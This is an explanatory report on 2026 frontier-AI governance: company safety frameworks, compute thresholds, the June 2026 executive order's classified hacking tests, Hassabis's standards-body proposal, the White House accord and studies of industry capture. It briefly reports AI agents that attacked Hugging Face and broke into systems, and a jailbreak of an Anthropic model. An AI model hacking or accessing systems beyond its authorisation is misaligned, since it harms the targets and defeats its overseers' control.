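In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, exposing a danger that OpenAI had partly foreseen. OpenAI had warned in its April 2025 framework that models able to act alone for long periods and get past its technical barriers could compromise its ability to track every other risk. But it classed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, which have no "high" or "critical" thresholds. The EU Code, by contrast, already required every signatory to assess loss of control and define tiers for it.

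On 31 July, OpenAI still listed the Preparedness Framework as last updated in 2025. Revising it in response to the attack would change the company's own rules but not its legal duties, which depend on the Frontier Governance Framework and the laws themselves. Those laws already required OpenAI to report the attack promptly in both California and the EU if it met their legal definitions. OpenAI had also committed to updating its report on a model if a serious incident undermined the case for accepting the model's risks.

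The two frameworks differ most in what happens at the highest level of danger. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The governance framework uses the same definition for its tier 3 but contains no such promise. OpenAI writes there only that it may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which is also the Code's condition. The governance framework is OpenAI's legally binding document in California, so the company could delete the promise to halt from the Preparedness Framework without changing the binding document.

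## Who sets the thresholds in US federal oversight of frontier models

OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's safety levels sort models by their capabilities, which developers measure by testing. A government that wants to supervise only the most capable models needs a way to identify them. In 2023 the US federal government used the amount of computing that went into training a model, and since June 2026 it has relied on secret tests of hacking ability.

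### Counting operations

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on anyone using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. With four trillion tokens, the same model would need 2.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the American one.

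Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their red-teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both numbers were provisional, and the department could replace them.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had used the higher number, 10^26 operations, almost four months earlier. It gave the number as an example of a simple test for models that might be dangerous enough to regulate. Its 24 authors included Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind. Others worked at universities and think tanks. The paper states that not every author endorsed every claim and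 that none spoke for an employer.

Developers' staff therefore helped to publish the 10^26 figure before the government used it. But executive orders do not cite their sources, and officials could have arrived at the number without the paper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so 10^26 was the next power of ten. It also suited the companies, because it was higher than the estimate for any model then on sale.

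EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute in the last round of talks on the AI Act, in December 2023. The Commission says this captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The negotiators seem to have decided which models they wanted to cover and then set the number to match. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it or change the figure.

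Sara Hooker, one of the 24 authors and then head of the research lab at the developer Cohere, criticized both numbers in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small recent models outperform much larger old ones, and a developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, which adds little or nothing to the computing used to train it.

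Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also of the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They defend the count only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. It works for this because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it spares small companies, which cannot afford so much computing. They do not think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

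Their reply works for models that the filter flags unnecessarily, since closer review will clear them. It is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody is required to review those. Most of Hooker's examples involve dangerous models being missed.

### The order of June 2026

After President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the number remained in state law, but for more than a year the federal government had no general test for which models to examine. On 2 June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), introduced a test based on models' abilities.

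The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the "covered frontier models" it targets. The order instead gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. Hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

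Under the official text, developers have a part in designing the voluntary framework under which they share their models. Some secondary accounts say they help write the threshold, but the text does not support this. The confusion may have arisen because the two tasks are in neighbouring paragraphs and had the same deadline.

| Question | Who decides under the order | Developers' part |
|---|---|---|
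| How to test hacking ability | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting others | Officials may share assessments with them |
| Where the threshold lies | The NSA's director, consulting CISA, two White House officials and the Department of War | None named |
| How companies share models | The same agencies as for the tests | They help to design the framework |
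| Whether to submit a model | The developer | The decision is theirs |
| Who else gets early access | The government and the developer together | They help to choose |

The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts communications and protects government networks, so it has its own expertise in hacking. NIST, which houses the institute that has published evaluations of Chinese models, has a smaller role. NIST's director advises on the programme as a whole but is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

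The order does not prevent the NSA from asking OpenAI or Anthropic where the threshold should be. Because the process is classified, outsiders do not know whether the agency has done so or what the tests contain. As with CAISI's private PortBench, secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions. But nobody outside the government can check whether the threshold is so high that it covers almost no models.

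Companies had more visible influence on the time allowed for testing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft.

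The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Summaries that describe the period as the 30 days before public release are therefore slightly wrong. The government may get a model well before the public does if the developer limits release to those partners for a while.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order still sets up substantial, lasting arrangements, including the NSA's tests and a review window before release. The Congressional Research Service, however, warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

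The framework was finished on time, but Constantin reported on 3 August in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) describes officials going over it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that day and the next. If so, the companies knew the rules for sharing their models while the public did not. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

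### How two releases went

Before the framework existed, the government intervened in the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes threats of export controls, licensing requirements and negotiations with several agencies that sometimes disagreed.

In June, Amazon told the government about a way to jailbreak an Anthropic model, and the government responded with export controls. The Congressional Research Service, apparently describing the same episode, writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Government and industry had never agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

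The new order would not have supplied that scale, because the NSA's threshold concerns how well a model can hack, not how easily a user can get past its safeguards with a jailbreak. A model's safeguards could go from adequate to useless without the model crossing that threshold.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July after its own negotiations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive" and said the company would learn from its first time through. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That is consistent with a voluntary scheme, but Axios reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models both got "nods from the government" before wide release. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose access to part of its market, so it would have had good reason to wait for a nod whether or not the nod had legal force.

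In these two cases, developers did not control the standard. The government had a good deal of power over them, but no public body had written down a threshold for when it would use that power. Much of the difficulty was a shortage of people who could write one. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that CAISI, which had an operating budget of $15 million, needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

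### The Hassabis proposal

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a remedy for this shortage in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency.

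The new body would choose benchmarks and the scores at which a model counts as "Frontier-class". It would test such models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other fields, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire excellent researchers and pay for large amounts of computing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

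Hassabis proposes introducing the scheme in stages. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment method had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The tests would change, perhaps every quarter. The body would at first develop them in consultation with the leading developers and "eventually" create its own held-out tests, which developers would not have seen.

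He wants independent tests to prevent overfitting to known questions. He does not mention that a company helping to write the tests for its own models might prefer easy ones. Held-out tests would help with both problems.

Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Fortune (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box also liked it. Hassabis told Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that his talks with the administration were going well and that he hoped the body would be working by the end of the year. Such broad support from the companies the body would supervise makes the proposal easier to carry out, but it is little indication of whether the body would be independent of them.

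The weak point in Hassabis's proposal is the timing. He proposes moving from voluntary to compulsory testing and from jointly developed to independent tests, but he does not require the tests to be independent before they become compulsory. Compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the method works, while independent tests would come whenever the body has the technical capacity. Until then, to sell in the United States, companies might need to pass tests that the largest developers had helped to write. A newcomer whose model had just reached the frontier would face tests designed around its rivals' products. Hassabis also does not say who decides whether the method works.

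Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned more generally against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Hassabis gives a partial answer. Models below the frontier would be exempt, so a start-up would pay nothing until it caught up, and outside auditors could help develop new tests. His case for consulting developers at the start is also reasonable, because they have the most experience of testing these models and the government has too few experts.

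But this need varies by field. The June order has the NSA assess hacking without naming developers as co-authors of the tests, and the British institute built its own simulated company network. A standards body could start with independent tests of hacking and consult developers where public expertise is thinner, perhaps on deception. It could also wait to make each test compulsory until people with no stake in the result had written or replaced it. This would slow Hassabis's plan somewhat but otherwise leave it intact.

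Industry funding matters less than whether the companies can withhold the money or choose the people who spend it. Large developers will also pay for New York's new office for frontier AI, but it is still part of a state department. Hassabis does not discuss whether companies would have either power.

### Who writes the auditor's standard

The federal government's next step gave companies more freedom than Hassabis had suggested. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police."

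The White House accord calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main clauses, which name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and say that models must not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". The named threats match two of OpenAI's three tracked categories but leave out the third, AI self-improvement. The clause on unintended access more likely reflects that summer's break-ins by companies' own AI agents.

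The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company designs the controls, it also decides what they are intended to do. As with the compliance audits in Illinois, the auditor does not have to assess whether the company set a high enough standard.

Nobody in government sets a fuller standard. According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord contains no detailed technical standards for the audit and names no auditors, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also finds no common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set standards and best practices themselves.

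Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but financial auditors have long worked under similar ones.

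*Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, is more suspicious. It cites a line saying that "it may make sense to codify" the steps into law, and argues that the signatories would then have written the rules in advance and shown that they already complied, while smaller competitors would have to build the same internal structure from scratch. The prediction concerns a law that does not exist, and legislators could change the terms, as California did when it turned company frameworks into duties. It also fits awkwardly with the newsletter's own observation that the companies had publicly asked for stricter oversight than the accord contains.

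The government has since added dates. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its members met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed to do:

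- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, have "minimum internal standards" for those controls;
- aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same date.

These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. But the standards are still internal, and the White House's statement does not mention officials approving them. An auditor hired on the December deadline could start work a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit against.

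## Studies of industry influence on AI rules

Companies openly set their own standards in the White House accord, but more often they influence rules through meetings that leave no public record. Comparing documents can show that a phrase in a statute came from a company, but it seldom shows who asked for it. Researchers have therefore interviewed people who work on AI policy, coded news reports, counted the sources cited in public comments and compared lists of risks.

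### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy against the public interest. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Most interviewees worked at universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer and another was a former one. The researchers did not approach anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

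The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy, asked for additions, and then asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews | What it means | An example the experts gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | Claims that regulation would cost the US an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct contact | Private meetings and dinners |
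| Academic capture | 10 | Influence through researchers | Funding laboratories that also need companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only the flattering ones | OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Deference to technical or social prestige | Politicians who like to be near a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence through journalism | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

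Four experts thought donations and gifts were important. Only one mentioned companies swamping officials with information, and only one mentioned companies obstructing standards bodies.

As examples of agenda-setting, experts cited Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments, both of which later rules drew on. They worried that such announcements set the terms for regulation before legislators had begun work. More than a year and a half later, California made safety frameworks a legal requirement and credited the companies with the practice. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of agenda-setting is not always harmful.

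The counts show how often experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The table the interviewer showed them may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random, and by design the study left out ways in which industry influence might benefit the public. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had already been captured. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about whether a given rule showed capture.

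Wei and colleagues mainly propose building more expertise outside the companies, for example by fully funding NIST and supporting academic research with money from independent sources. They also recommend stricter limits on officials who leave for industry jobs, disclosure of lobbying, and earlier access for civil society. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought little could be done about deference to prestige.

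### Influence as the news reports it

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper presented in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for evidence of industry influence in 100 news articles. The researchers, several of them at Trinity College Dublin, first drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture from earlier research, press reports and weekly discussions among seven experts.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
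|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving to industry jobs, or owning shares in companies they regulate |
| Market influence | 4 | Enlisting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws |
| Influence on knowledge and debate | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks |

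Twenty-five of the articles were drawn at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also covered the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

Two people read each article separately, chose mechanisms from the list and copied out the passages that supported their choices. They then discussed every disagreement. One article, for example, reported a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as an attempt to get closer to the German government. One reader labelled this economic coercion of a government and the other did not. The team decided that the label should cover only explicit threats, so it removed the label from this article.

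The readers ended up with 249 instances and found none in 11 of the Reuters articles. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. Exact matches are hard to achieve with 27 labels, but the 35 complete mismatches suggest that another pair of readers could have reached a quite different total.

An "instance" is also much less than capture as Wei and colleagues define it. A company that breaks copyright law may do real harm, but breaking the law does not itself change any policy. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or show that any mechanism affected a rule.

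The choice of articles also strongly affects the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The Reuters figure doesn't show that lobbying is rare, because news agencies report public events such as copyright lawsuits but usually not meetings between lobbyists and officials. News coverage is better evidence of the variety of tactics, and of the arguments that companies and politicians make in public, than of how common lobbying is.

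In 49 articles, the readers found a justification for what they had labelled as capture, and they sorted these justifications into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race, came third, and competitiveness came fourth (12).

### Evidence in public comments

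US agencies often invite comments before they make a rule or issue guidance. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They asked whether companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, as some theories of regulatory capture predict.

In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses also didn't stand out for citing themselves. 38 commenters made 55% of all the self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

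A language model extracted the citations, and about four in five of its extractions were correct when the researchers checked them against a hand-labelled sample. The business category includes all kinds of companies, so a frontier developer may behave differently from the average. The researchers also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical evidence. A company that can arrange private meetings also has less need to cite sources in its comments.

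An agency's citation of a comment also doesn't show that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time they cited a comment. Agencies may cite comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

### Comparing company and government lists

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, researchers at several American universities and the company Virtue AI read line by line through eight government documents from the EU, the US and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. They found 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories.

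The company policies were mostly rules for customers, such as a ban on using a chatbot to harass someone. The researchers excluded safety frameworks because they wanted company documents comparable to legal prohibitions. Their work therefore cannot show whether governments copied the frameworks' categories.

The paper does show that companies collectively listed more risks than governments did. EU law covered 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act attached mandatory requirements to only seven. China also covered 23. The paper gives two counts for the US, 16 and 20.

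All three jurisdictions listed risks such as privacy violations, discrimination and automated decision-making. Only the US government listed harm to workers, such as worse jobs and excessive surveillance, and no company policy mentioned this harm. Company policies covered encouragement of self-harm, which government documents often left out. The researchers did not calculate the overall overlap between companies and governments.

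The gap on workers depends partly on which documents the researchers compared. They used OpenAI's usage policies, not its GPT-4 system card, which had named economic impacts as a risk.

The study measured agreement between company policies and a regulation only for China. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies covered about 90% of the 20 risk categories in China's rules on generative AI. The two companies were also the only ones in the study to prohibit "disrupting social order", a category found in no government document outside China. In this case, the companies had probably adopted the state's categories.

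All this describes 2024, before the EU Code and the American state laws. More recent studies use the AI Risk Repository, a list of risks that MIT researchers compile from published work and sort into 24 types.

- *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) matches the risks that OpenAI prioritises for testing to the 24 types.
- *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the repository with reports by committees of US state legislatures.
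- *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) applies the same 24 types to 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026.

None of the three sets government documents beside company ones, but their common list would make that comparison fairly easy.

### Do firms gain because rules raise rivals' costs?

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. The costs of a rule do not shrink with the size of the company. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. The larger company might welcome the rule because it hurts the smaller one more.

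Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the theory to AI. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the leading firms, because those firms are organised and have a lot at stake, while the public's interest is spread thinly over millions of people. He would rather have courts apply general laws on fraud, injury and contracts. His argument is mainly theoretical and historical, so it gives a reason to look for this effect in AI rules but doesn't show that it exists.

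There is good evidence that large developers usually fight regulation, which makes the theory look weaker. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. The public arguments that Birhane and colleagues found were overwhelmingly against regulation.

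One of the two doubters reasoned that developers had little to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That was plausible in early 2024 but no longer is. The other thought that legal costs hardly matter to anyone who can afford a billion-dollar training run, which is still persuasive as applied to frontier companies.

Exemptions for small companies also count against the theory. California requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the example company with $50 million would pay nothing for one. But a company just over the threshold would spend 1% of its revenue, 20 times the share spent by the company with $10 billion. The trade associations' objection to California's reliance on size would make sense if their larger members wanted smaller rivals to bear the same costs, though it may have been sincere.

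One of the experts offered a modest version of the theory to explain why some companies support regulation. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's letter supporting California's law fits this explanation but does not show the company's motive.

The best test would be to see whether fewer companies reach the frontier after the rules take effect, and how much the ones that reach it spend on compliance. It is too early for that because California's law has been in force for less than a year and the other two states' laws have not yet taken effect.

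### Do catastrophes draw attention away from present harms?

According to another theory, developers benefit when officials worry about engineered pandemics and runaway models, because officials then spend less time on discrimination, privacy or working conditions. Rules about rare disasters would also cost companies less in their ordinary business. Tran and colleagues cite a related argument by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge that companies can use technical claims about safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards.

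The EU Code gives the theory its strongest support, because its drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory risks while companies were lobbying over the drafts. American federal documents offer some support too. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* finds that they deal with security, robustness and governance more often than with most social, economic and environmental risks.

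But the same study finds that emerging risks also get comparatively little attention. They would probably get more if companies had succeeded in turning officials towards speculative dangers. NIST's generative AI profile is also evidence against the theory that companies did this, since NIST added environmental harm and intellectual property to its list and removed speculative risks from advanced systems.

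One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies played down catastrophes in their dealings with policymakers, which would also count against the theory if true. Executives who opposed regulation claimed that the people who build AI understand it and are not afraid of it. None of the 11 groups of arguments in the news study concerned catastrophic risk, even though the articles were published around international summits, the first of which was devoted to AI safety. This is limited evidence, because the readers recorded only arguments that they thought served to justify capture, and so might not have counted a chief executive's warning about bioweapons.

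Companies can divert attention without mentioning catastrophes. One expert complained that the focus on chatbots and image generators let other uses of AI, such as policing and surveillance, escape scrutiny. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses, which cover discrimination in hiring and lending, after an industry campaign to "simplify" the law. This campaign may have done more to delay protection from present harms than any warning of catastrophe. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the European Commission had accepted the industry's case uncritically.

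Every company usage policy in the 2024 comparison covered privacy and harassment, but these policies mainly restrict what customers may do. Companies' promises about their own conduct, in their safety frameworks, concern catastrophes. The usage policies therefore do not refute the theory, because a company can list many present harms and still leave most of the responsibility for them to its users.

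Neither the interviews nor the news study measured whether time spent on catastrophes reduces the time spent on other harms. Settling the matter would require that evidence, because a legislature could address both.

### Do regulators have anywhere else to turn?

Defenders of borrowing developers' safety categories say governments had no choice, and that an imperfect threshold from Anthropic was better than none. They argue that developers, unlike most officials, knew what their models could do, and that waiting for an independent science of AI risk would have left the public unprotected.

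The argument fails for risk categories because regulators could have found the same knowledge elsewhere. The AI Risk Repository draws on dozens of published documents and covers far more than any company's safety framework. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society groups were ready to give American agencies more published evidence than businesses did.

People outside the frontier AI developers can also write some tests. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), for example, is a safety benchmark built from the 314 risks in government and company documents. The British institute's simulated company network did not come from a frontier developer either.

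The argument is much stronger for facts about particular models. A regulator cannot learn from published research how an unreleased model behaves or what a developer's own tests found. Tran and colleagues counted citations, but a single unpublished result from OpenAI might be more useful to an official than 50 references.

However, companies are partly responsible for this dependence. The experts said that developers withheld details of their models and training data, and that academics needed industry's computing power to study large models at all. A company that keeps its test results secret has little basis for complaining that regulators are ignorant, or for citing their ignorance as a reason to adopt its thresholds. Developers with legitimate reasons for secrecy can still share their results with a government in confidence.

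One way to test the claim that borrowing is only a start is to see whether governments later replace what they borrowed. One of the experts warned that the period before a law is drafted may be the most important, because it determines what the law looks like. New York and Illinois adapted California's law within ten months of its signing. Both kept the provision that lets developers set their own thresholds, though Illinois added yearly audits.
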